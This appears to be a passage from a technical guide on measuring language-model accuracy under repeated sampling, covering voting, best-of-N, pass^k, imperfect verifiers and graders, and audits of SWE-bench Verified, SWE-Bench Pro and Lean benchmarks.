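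Ideally, a system would vote only on questions where voting helps. A router given the correct answers, and so able to pick the best number of samples for each question, would have raised Qwen's accuracy to 48.6%, although Bahuguna estimates that some of this improvement comes from choosing and scoring on the same samples. He then tested a method that didn't use the correct answers. It drew eight samples, accepted their most common answer if at least three quarters agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. This saved samples but made no real difference to accuracy. Agreement was a poor guide to correctness. Even on the questions where Qwen's samples agreed most, its vote was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, lower than on the questions where its samples agreed least.

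Those percentages don't apply to current reasoning models, which answer most GPQA-Diamond questions correctly. Voting works well when the most common answer is usually correct. In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025) estimated that voting over unlimited samples would give OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b an accuracy of 90.0% on the 2025 AIME. Their method saves much of the computation by stopping once the leading answer is clearly ahead, which may take three samples on an easy problem and far more on a close one.

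Komiyama and colleagues also found that mixing models can raise the limit itself. Suppose two models both give the correct answer 40% of the time, but one gives wrong answer X 50% of the time and the other gives wrong answer Y 50% of the time. A vote among samples from either model alone picks the wrong answer. If half the samples come from each model, the correct answer stays at 40% while X and Y drop to 25% each, so the vote picks the correct answer. On the 2025 AIME, adding a weaker model with a limit of 73.0% to gpt-oss-20b raised the limit from 90.0% to 93.3%, a gain of only one problem out of 30.

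A model can also read all the samples and choose between them based on their reasoning. *PoTRE* (2026) tests this on tasks where one of four attempts was correct but a wrong answer outvoted it. Depending on the model, this method recovered the correct answer in 22% to 41% of these cases, while voting by definition recovers none. The model can also overrule a correct vote, and these cases don't measure how often that happens.

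### Best-of-N

In *best-of-N*, the system draws N samples, scores each one, and returns the sample with the highest score. The scores often come from a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which responses people would prefer or which solutions are correct. They can also come from a language model instructed to grade the samples, or from the probabilities that the original model assigned to its own words.

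Unlike a vote, best-of-N can return a correct answer that appears only once. Its accuracy would equal coverage if the scorer were perfect. In practice, accuracy depends on whether the scorer gives its highest score to a correct sample, which gets harder as N grows. If, for example, one sample in 200 is a wrong answer that the scorer rates above every correct one, the coverage formula gives the chance of drawing at least one such sample as 5% with ten samples, 39% with 100 and 92% with 512.

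Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, saw accuracy rise and then fall in this way when they used a reward model to choose among up to 512 samples from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had dropped to 71.5% by 512 samples. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

Yu and colleagues think this happens because a reward model is accurate mainly on the kinds of response it saw in training. A larger pool contains more unusual responses, some of which get high scores for superficial reasons such as formatting. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical responses. Its predictions are poor on unusual responses, so they subtracted the size of the prediction error from the score. On GSM8K, accuracy at 512 samples rose to 81.1%. On BIG-Bench Hard, whose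 tasks are very unlike the reward model's training data, accuracy with the combined score still fell, to 11.0%. The penalty alone reached 22.1%, so adding the reward model's score made the selection less accurate.

Using the model's own confidence as the score needs no extra network, but it can make accuracy fall as samples are added. Hariri and colleagues averaged the log probabilities of the tokens in each response and returned the response with the highest average. For the Qwen3 model above, accuracy fell from 75.6% with one sample to 65.8% with 80. Summing the log probabilities instead gave 77.5%. Unlike the average, the sum favours short responses, because every token adds a negative number.

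Results from Bahuguna suggest why such an average is a poor guide to correctness. He found that a related measure, the model's uncertainty at each token averaged over the whole response, mostly reflected fluency. The responses were about 600 tokens long, and only one of those tokens was the answer. Confidence in the answer token was no more useful for choosing between samples of the same question. Even when a sample disagreed with the vote, the model typically gave the letter it wrote at least several hundred million times the probability of the next best option, because its reasoning had already committed it to an answer.

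A scorer that reads the reasoning does better. Hariri and colleagues had a language model grade each sample for the 186 competition problems from the previous section, without seeing the answer key. With gpt-oss-20b at high effort, choosing the top-rated of 80 samples gave 81.7% accuracy, while coverage was 93.5%. Across the four configurations they tried, accuracy was 8 to 16 percentage points below coverage.

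### Voting with scores

A weighted vote combines voting and scoring by weighting each sample's vote by its score. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, compared it with the plain vote and best-of-N on the same samples, 16 per problem from a small model on 441 hard geometry problems. Single-sample accuracy was 24.2% and coverage was 68.9%. The plain vote got 33.6%, best-of-N 36.5% and the weighted vote 38.0%.

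The better rule for a given problem depended on how often the correct answer appeared among the samples. When it appeared once, best-of-N chose it 15% of the time and the weighted vote 5% of the time. When it appeared at least three times, the weighted vote chose it 76% of the time and best-of-N 68% of the time. A weighted vote still favors frequent answers, so it tends to pass over a correct answer that appears only once.

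This also explains why drawing more samples helped so little. Going from 8 samples to 16 raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the weighted vote's accuracy rose only from 37.9% to 38.0%. In most of the newly covered problems, the correct answer had just appeared for the first time, and those problems are the hardest for any of the rules.

Some of that coverage may not have been worth recovering. Yue and Qu gave a language model 195 solutions that ended in the correct number, without telling it that they did, and asked whether the reasoning followed from the premises. The model accepted 12 of them. It may have been too strict, since about 12% of all its rejections, including those of solutions with wrong answers, concerned facts that the written problem didn't settle. Even so, many of the correct answers probably rested on faulty arguments.

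Komiyama and colleagues argue that voting is the safer rule because extra samples rarely harm it much, whereas a learned score can be exploited. The evidence on benchmark averages mostly supports them, since none of the votes above lost accuracy as sharply as best-of-N did on BIG-Bench Hard. But on an individual question where the model's most common answer is wrong, voting is no safer, and only a scorer has any chance of picking the right answer.

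### Getting it right every time

A system that handles the same kind of request thousands of times a day must be correct on every run, so one success among many failures is not enough. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, researchers asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but in a handful of cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent.

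The *all-correct rate*, usually written pass^k, is the expected share of items for which all k samples are correct. For one item with success rate p and independent samples,

chance that all k samples are correct = p^k

With p = 0.9 and k = 8, the chance that all eight samples are correct is 0.43, and the chance that at least one is correct is 0.99999999. Both probabilities are for the same model on the same item, and both equal 0.9 at k = 1.

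To estimate the all-correct rate from n samples of which c are correct, evaluators count groups of k as they do for coverage, but keep only those with no wrong sample:

estimated all-correct rate at k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Differences between items raise the all-correct rate but lower coverage. The three items in the previous section, with success rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.01, have an all-correct rate of 12% at ten samples, nearly all of it from the easiest item. If every item had their average success rate of 0.40, the all-correct rate would be 0.01%. As k grows, the rate approaches the share of items that the model never gets wrong.

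With 80 samples per problem, the Qwen3 model answered more than 90% of 120 competition problems correctly at least once, but only 43.3% correctly every time (the all-correct rate).

Voting can make a system more consistent. If the model answers an item correctly 90% of the time, a majority vote over five samples is right 99.1% of the time. Eight such votes in a row are all right 93% of the time, compared with 43% for eight single samples. But if the model's most common answer to an item is wrong, voting makes the system give that wrong answer more consistently.

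### Humanity's First Exam

Some inconsistency is expected on competition problems because they are hard. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether leading models are consistent on questions that people find easy. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In others, it must follow a simple rule, track an object through a few moves or read a sign.

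The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family consists of an original question and three variants with the same logic but different names, wording or pictures. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved the original. For every question, they also required at least one model from a test panel to have answered incorrectly at least once in four tries.

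Eighteen models then answered each question six times. The main measure is the all-correct rate for a whole family of four questions at four samples per question, so all 16 answers have to be right. This standard is severe because a single error can sharply lower the score. If a model gets one of its six answers to a question wrong, only 5 of the 15 possible groups of four answers to that question contain no error, and the family's score falls to a third even if every answer to the other three questions was right.

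The five best models had single-sample accuracies of 96% to 98%. They all got at least one answer right in every family, but their average all-correct rate for families was 85.8%. Small differences on a single try became large ones:

| Model | Single-sample accuracy | All-correct rate, one question, 4 samples | All-correct rate, whole family, 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
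| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The gap that Kelly and colleagues present as a lack of reliability mixes two kinds of failure. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six samples, and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes. GPT-6.2 Astra hardly varied between runs. Its single-sample accuracy and its all-correct rate per question are almost equal, so most of its lost families must contain one question that it reliably fails and three similar ones that it reliably solves, and asking it again would not help. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, often gave different answers to the same question.

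Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of families it got entirely right from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. Misread images accounted for about three quarters of all wrong answers.

Because the researchers selected questions that some model had failed, the results don't show how often these models fail on everyday requests. Most of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, which makes the selection less unfair to them but doesn't make the questions typical. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because each human tester answered a question only once and never saw the variants. The testers got 90.8% of the original questions right, but nobody knows how many families a person would answer without a mistake.

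### Which number answers which question

The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 on 120 problems include every one of these measures for one model:

| Practical question | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the answer right if a user asks once? | Single-sample accuracy | 75.6% |
| How often is it right if the system draws 80 samples and votes? | Accuracy of the vote at 80 | 78.3% |
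| How many problems could it solve in 80 tries with a perfect checker? | Coverage at 80 | 91.7% |
| How many problems can it solve 80 times in a row? | All-correct rate at 80 | 43.3% |

For generating proofs that a proof checker will verify, the relevant measure is coverage at the number of samples the budget allows. For a chatbot that answers each question once, it is single-sample accuracy. If a product chooses its answer by voting or ranking, the developer has to measure the accuracy of that whole procedure, because neither coverage nor single-sample accuracy determines it. The all-correct rate matters most for work that runs unattended, where one error in a long series can do serious harm.

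Suppose a chart shows this model's 91.7% coverage at 80 samples next to a rival's 85% single-sample accuracy, with the measures named only in small print. The model appears to lead by almost seven points, but its single-sample accuracy is more than nine points below the rival's. Using the same measure for both isn't enough if the number of samples differs, because coverage rises with k and the all-correct rate falls. Even a chart of one model can mislead if it plots only coverage against the number of samples. Coverage rises steadily, while the accuracy of the answers that users receive may stop improving after a few dozen samples, or begin to fall.

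## Repeated sampling with a checker that passes wrong answers

A programmer who asks a model for code can run tests on the result and ask again if they fail. An automated system can draw thousands of samples this way, until a verifier accepts one. It can find a correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples, which a plurality vote would almost never return. But most verifiers also accept some wrong answers, and the system returns the first answer the verifier accepts, even if it is wrong.

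### The limit on accuracy

For one item, let p be the model's success rate, t the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A sample is correct and passes with probability p·t. It is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)·f. The system throws the rest away, so

share of accepted answers that are correct = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

This formula does not depend on the number of attempts. If the samples are independent, an answer that passes on the 200th attempt is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first. Extra attempts do make it more likely that the system returns an answer.

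A verifier that accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones has t = 1 and f = 0.05. A model with a success rate of 10% produces 100 correct answers in 1,000 samples. All 100 pass the verifier, along with 45 of the 900 wrong answers, so 69% of the accepted answers are correct. With the same verifier, a model with a success rate of 50% gets 500 correct answers and 25 wrong ones accepted, so 95% of its accepted answers are correct. At a success rate of 1%, the figure is 17%.

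Most systems also have a budget. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that with at most N attempts,

chance of returning a correct answer = (p·t / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = p·t + (1 − p)·f

Here s is the chance that a single sample passes, so the formula multiplies the limit by the chance that anything passes at all. For the model with a success rate of 10%, it gives:

| Attempts allowed | Coverage | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
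|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 37% | 17% | 46% |
| 20 | 88% | 66% | 30% | 4% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 69% | 31% | under 0.1% |

With few attempts, the system does almost as well as it would with a perfect verifier. The difference becomes clear only with more attempts, so a small trial can make a verifier that passes wrong answers look reliable.

Checking each answer several times raises the limit only if it raises the ratio t/f. Iyengar tested this on public data in which eight language models had judged a Llama model's answers to the MATH-500 problems. Replacing one verdict from a random judge with a majority vote of nine verdicts raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The system's accuracy barely changed. The judges tended to make the same mistakes, and a third of the wrong answers were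 accepted by at least six of the eight. On GPQA's science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less. Nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy with 64 samples by 4.8 percentage points.

### When the benchmark's grader makes the same mistake

If the benchmark's own grader has false positives, its errors count as successes. Suppose an evaluator measures coverage with k samples on an item that the model can never solve, and each wrong answer independently has a chance f of passing. Then

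chance that the item counts as solved = 1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 0.01, this is 1% for one sample, 10% for ten and 63% for 100. A grader that barely changes single-sample accuracy can therefore greatly inflate measured coverage.

For example, a model that always solves half of a benchmark's items and never solves the other half has a true coverage of 50% at every k. With this grader, its measured coverage would be 50.5% with one sample, 55% with ten, 82% with 100 and almost 100% with 1,000. The whole rise would come from grading errors, though on a chart it would look like steady progress on hard problems. With unlimited samples, measured coverage becomes the share of items on which the model has any chance of producing something that passes.

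Real false positive rates vary a lot between items, which can greatly reduce how much false positives inflate coverage. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs for competitive programming problems and found that the public tests had a false positive rate of zero on most problems and a high one on a few. If f averages 1% because it is 50% on one item in fifty and zero on the rest, false positives can add at most two percentage points to coverage, no matter how large k is. So an evaluator can't correct a coverage curve with the average rate alone.

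One partial remedy is to require two accepted samples before crediting an item. For f = 0.01 and k = 100, this lowers the chance of crediting an impossible item from 63% to 26%, but it also misses items that the model solved only once. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem with image generators in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, where they drew 256 images per prompt and graded them automatically. They based their claims on moderate values of k. They also confirmed their comparisons by using a version of coverage that false positives don't affect and by measuring the graders' false positive rates directly.

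Lucky guesses and faulty reasoning that reach the right answer inflate coverage much as false positives do. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@k, which credits a sample only if a language model also judges the reasoning correct. It reports that base models often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, which would weaken the case that they can already solve everything that models trained with reinforcement learning can.

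The stricter measure also relies on an imperfect checker, though. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes an experiment that corrupted the reasoning and the final answer of solutions separately. With two of the models tested, the measure collapsed when the final answer was wrong, which suggests that the judge relied heavily on the answer. Such a judge adds little where answers are mostly right, and the average gap between ordinary coverage and the stricter measure shrank from 19.7 to 4.1 percentage points over two generations of models.

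### Weak models and thin tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested whether a weak model can match a strong one by generating solutions until one passes the tests. They needed tasks with both a checker that passes some wrong answers and a much better grader, and two programming benchmarks already had both. The original HumanEval has fewer than ten tests per problem on average. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, extended it to an average of 764, which lowered models' measured coverage by at most 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on the number of samples k. MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks, has a similar extension.

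Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and extended tests to decide whether a program was correct. In one task, the program has to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's solution also rounded them down to integers, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers. For most models, the researchers had 200 samples per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem. They calculated what share of the programs that passed the original tests were correct, which is the accuracy the system would reach with unlimited samples.

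That limit rose almost linearly with single-sample accuracy. For several of the weaker models, it was below GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy, so even infinitely many samples would not have let them match one sample from GPT-4o. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, and better tests would raise the limits. If the researchers had used the original tests as both verifier and grader, every accepted program would have counted as correct and they would have seen no limit.

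The paper's "false positive rate" is the share of accepted programs that are wrong. It differs from f and can even move in the opposite direction. When Iyengar calculated f from the HumanEval samples of 17 models, it rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is probably because a strong model's wrong programs tend to fail only on rare inputs, while a weak model's are often plainly broken. But a strong model also writes far fewer wrong programs. With those values of f, t = 1, and made-up success rates of 10% for the weak model and 90% for the strong one, the formula gives limits of 88% and 97%.

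This also means a false positive rate measured on one model's answers can't be reused for another. Iyengar found the same pattern for reward models with a fixed pass mark: 16 of 19 accepted a larger share of wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. Resetting the pass mark for each model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, removed the difference, but a fixed set of tests has no pass mark to adjust.

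The models in Stroebl's experiment are now old and the tasks are easy by current standards, so the specific limits no longer matter much. The argument still applies to any task where the tests miss some errors.

### When wrong answers carry a cost

In software, a wrong answer can be much worse than no answer, because code that passes its tests may go into use with a hidden bug. So far, the two have counted the same. Stroebl and colleagues instead gave a system 1 point for returning a correct program, nothing for returning none, and a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for returning a wrong one. They replayed the samples in 1,000 random orders to find the best number of attempts. With a penalty of 4, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the comparison, even with computation treated as free, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

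The finite optimum of five comes from mixing easy and hard items. For any single item, the formula for accepted answers implies that it is best to keep sampling until an answer passes if an accepted answer is worth more than zero on average, and not to start if it is worth less than zero.

Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model to Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 87%, and 42% are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. By the formula above, an accepted program is correct 96% of the time on an easy task but only 37% of the time on a hard one.

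With a penalty of 1, the first attempt gains 0.45 points per task on average, mostly from easy tasks. About 83% of the remaining tasks are hard, and a second attempt gains 0.02 points. After that, 97% of the remaining tasks are hard, and a third attempt loses 0.01 points. The system should therefore give up after two failures, because repeated failure is evidence that it can't trust the tests for that task.

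Accepted answers become less reliable at different rates for different models. For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones rose more slowly as the number of attempts grew, so the best number of attempts was much higher, especially when the penalty was low. The researchers could not explain the difference.

### How strict the verifier should be

Many verifiers give a score instead of a verdict, and the operator sets the pass mark. Raising the pass mark lowers both f and t. With only one attempt, this can reduce the share of problems solved. In Iyengar's analysis of a software agent on SWE-bench Verified, requiring a score of 0.5 lowered the share of issues the agent fixed with one attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct repairs and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar's planning method selected no filter for one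 attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out how this trade-off determines accuracy. They plot t against f for every possible pass mark, which gives the verifier's *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic). A lenient pass mark is near the top right of the curve, where nearly everything passes, and a strict one is near the bottom left. *Rejection sampling* means drawing answers until one passes. The formula for accepted answers gives its accuracy at the chosen point on the curve. It needs an average of 1 / (p·t + (1 − p)·f) samples.

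Suppose a model has a success rate of 20%, and two verifiers each have a lenient setting that accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones. At that setting, both give an accuracy of 33% with an average of 1.7 samples, so a trial there would show no difference between them. Each also has a strict setting that accepts 40% of correct answers. The first verifier's strict setting accepts only 1% of wrong answers, so accuracy rises to 91% with an average of 11.4 samples. The second verifier's strict setting accepts 20% of wrong answers, so accuracy stays at 33% while the average number of samples rises to 4.2.

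With an unlimited budget, accuracy depends only on how steeply the curve leaves the origin. If the slope there is m,

limit on accuracy = m·p / (m·p + 1 − p)

If some pass mark lets through correct answers but no wrong ones, the limit is 100%. Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-N has the same limit, and that this limit can't be predicted from results at small budgets. Even if the ROC curve is *concave*, meaning that it only bends downwards, accuracy that is still rising may soon level off or may continue to 100%.

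When a reward model's curve is concave, higher-scoring answers are always at least as likely to be correct as lower-scoring ones, so best-of-N never loses accuracy as N grows. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard collapsed as N grew, so the reward model's curve can't have been concave on every question.

For a concave curve, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples, because it stops early when a good answer comes up and saves samples for when one doesn't. But nobody knows in advance how many samples it will need, and it is harder to run in parallel.

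To test the theory, Dorner and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to each of a few grade-school problems and had Qwen3 and Llama models score them from 0 to 10. The ROC curves estimated from those scores closely predicted the accuracy of both methods. On one problem, best-of-N was almost equally accurate with different verifiers for up to three samples, but its accuracy then diverged. They also ran both methods on the full GSM8K and MATH-500 test sets. Rejection sampling was more accurate at small budgets, and best-of-N caught up at larger ones. On GSM8K, verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters performed equally well with few samples, but a gap appeared as the number grew. The proofs cover one question at a time, so these results are the main evidence that the pattern also holds for whole benchmarks.

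### Checkers that never pass a wrong answer

All of these limits disappear when f is zero. The formula then gives 100% for any positive p and t, so a weak model with enough attempts can match a strong one on every item it has some chance of solving. A verifier that rejects some correct answers only makes the search longer. Measured coverage also becomes trustworthy at any k, because an impossible item cannot pass.

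Formal proofs come closest to this. In a language such as Lean, the model writes both the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Mistakes are still possible. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that made Lean display a bogus proof as checked. But such bugs are rare, and developers can fix them for everyone at once, whereas they have to improve inadequate tests task by task.

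The kernel establishes only that the proof proves the formal statement. Someone still has to check that the statement means the same as the original question. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five Lean benchmarks and their variants. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and for 398 of them Lean could confirm a defect, such as a false theorem. These totals count some problems more than once, so they aren't error rates. Many of the warnings concern Lean's conventions for arithmetic. For natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so an ordinary-looking formula can have an unintended meaning. In one benchmark, a mistranslated condition contradicted itself, which made the theorem trivial to prove because anything follows from a contradiction.

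A statement that is too easy to prove inflates a score, while a false one lowers it. Extra samples increase the inflation, as they do when a grader passes wrong answers, because they give the model more chances to find the unintended proof.

A formal statement can also reveal the answer. The natural theorem for the bases problem from the first section states that the sum of the bases is 70, and proving this is easier than finding the sum. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) corrects this in one version of a popular benchmark by removing the solution from such statements, so the model must supply it.

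Sometimes the error is in the original question. In November 2025, Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for problem 124 in a collection of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof was valid, but it settled a weaker version of the problem. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on a forum whether the proof was a big deal, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody first had to confirm that the formal statement was right. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result.

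Benchmark builders now check the statements as well as the proofs. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems in Lean, periodically has AI systems attempt its statements, which can lead to faulty ones being revised. Most of the 68 Erdős conjectures in a recent Epoch AI benchmark come from that collection. Epoch AI had to translate some problems itself, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom compared each of those formal statements with the original. A model can get credit by proving either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture doesn't automatically count against the model.

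## How graders misjudge answers

Few benchmarks have a grader as reliable as a proof checker. Answer matching, tests and language-model judges all reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. Their error rates can also differ between models, which changes rankings as well as scores.

### Finding and matching the answer

The simplest grader compares the extracted answer with the key, character by character. If the key has "$5" and the model writes "5 dollars", the model gets no credit for a correct answer. To avoid this, many graders first remove currency signs, units and commas from both. But looser matching creates false positives. A grader that ignores units will accept "5 cents", and one that takes the last number in the response will accept "She has $7 left, because she spent $5".

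Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often such programs get the verdict right. On VerifyBench, a set of responses with human-checked verdicts, the mathematics matching library math-verify was right 67% of the time, while GPT-4o, acting as a judge, was right 94% of the time. Part of the gap is probably due to the multiple-choice and text answers in the set, which a mathematics library isn't built for. On a harder version of the set the gap was smaller, with math-verify at 76% and GPT-4o at 84%.

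A grading program can misjudge even multiple-choice answers, because it has to find the chosen letter in the response. Nordfors (2026), in *The Metanym Game*, gave twelve models the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond and told them to end with a line such as "Answer: B", but some responses didn't. When Nordfors counted only explicit final answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 80.8% to 77.3%, a difference of seven questions, and dropped from first place to below Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 78.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 72.2% to 70.7% and GPT-4.1 mini from 63.1% to 60.1%, while the other nine models kept their scores.

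Both rules have flaws. The strict one also tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and the lenient one gave Gemini 3.1 Pro credit for six responses that never stated a final answer. Nordfors also checked the verdicts with a second extraction program, written independently of the first. The two programs agreed on every response from ten of the models but disagreed on some responses from the two Gemini models, almost always because the second program couldn't read an answer inside `\boxed{}`.

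The length limit had a much larger effect than either rule. Nordfors's first run limited responses to 2,048 tokens, and 103 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 198 responses had no readable answer. Counting them as wrong gave the model a score of 41%. Nordfors then raised the limit to 8,192 tokens and repeated only those questions, which produced the 80.8% score.

Agents can similarly lose credit after completing a task correctly. AppWorld is a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. Some of its tasks require an action but no answer, and many agents finished these by submitting a short report, which the grader automatically failed. *Harness as a Language* (2026) reports that agents lost 14.9% of tasks this way. After the researchers explained the expected submission format more clearly, only one of 1,251 agents made the mistake.

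One way to limit such errors is to grade with a strict program first and use a more flexible grader only for answers the program can't read. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) uses six text patterns to find multiple-choice answers and sends only the unmatched responses to a language model. It records which method produced each verdict, so readers can see how much of a score depends on the language model.

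### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Programming benchmarks usually run the model's code through *unit tests*, short programs that call the code with chosen inputs and check the results. The results don't depend on how the code is written, so unit tests avoid most problems of matching text. But someone has to write the tests, which may check more or less than the task requires.

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from bug fixes in open-source Python projects. A model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others check that the rest of the software still works. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

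OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because the original SWE-bench had many unfair tasks. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many bad tasks had passed this review. The new audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they found.

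OpenAI found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 tasks it audited (59.4%), which is about 16% of all 500 tasks. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Auditing the tasks a model fails is a good way to find tests that reject correct code, but it will miss many tests that accept wrong code.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they required a particular implementation. One task concerns Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of a program. The bug report is a request for the diagrams to show the data types that programmers have written in their code. The project's own repair added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, although the name does not appear in the bug report. If a model solves the problem without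 a function of that name, the tests stop with an import error before they check any diagrams.

Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide, because they checked for features that the description left out. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the function `nthroot_mod` should find every x for which xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. According to the bug report, the function misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The project's repair fixed this bug and two others, and the tests cover all three. The models saw only the one report, so they often fixed the bug it described but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% of tasks had other problems.

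The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, the maximum score would be 83.6%, so the slowdown could easily have come from the tests rather than the models.

But some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of Django introduced it. The model had apparently learned this from Django's release notes during training.

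OpenAI then tested for such memories more systematically. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the tests and the original repair, and had 15 turns to draw details of the task out of another model. The models tested were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. After every turn, a judge model rated how much new detail the tested model had produced, and GPT-5 adjusted its approach. A second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't supplied the details itself.

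For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's ID alone, and Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a code comment word for word. OpenAI published examples but no rates, so the probe shows that the models had seen some of the tasks but not how much this raised their scores. Such recall makes narrow tests worse than random errors, because they reject a good repair by a model that has never seen the task but pass a model that remembers the name `get_annotation`.

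### Passing broken tasks on SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro too. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed twice.

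In one review, AI agents ran the tests, read the project's code and investigated how models had failed. A researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and found 249 broken ones, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. OpenAI sorted the faults into four main types:

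| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details that the task never mentions | Too low |
| Underspecified prompt | The task leaves out a requirement that the hidden tests check | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes | Too high |
| Misleading prompt | The task points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Too low |

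The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project whose instructions specify a single space where the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the top-scoring model must have passed some of the broken ones. It passed 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound ones, so at least 105 of the tasks it passed were among the 249 they counted as broken. By the agents' count of 531 sound tasks, it passed at least 56 of the 200 broken ones.

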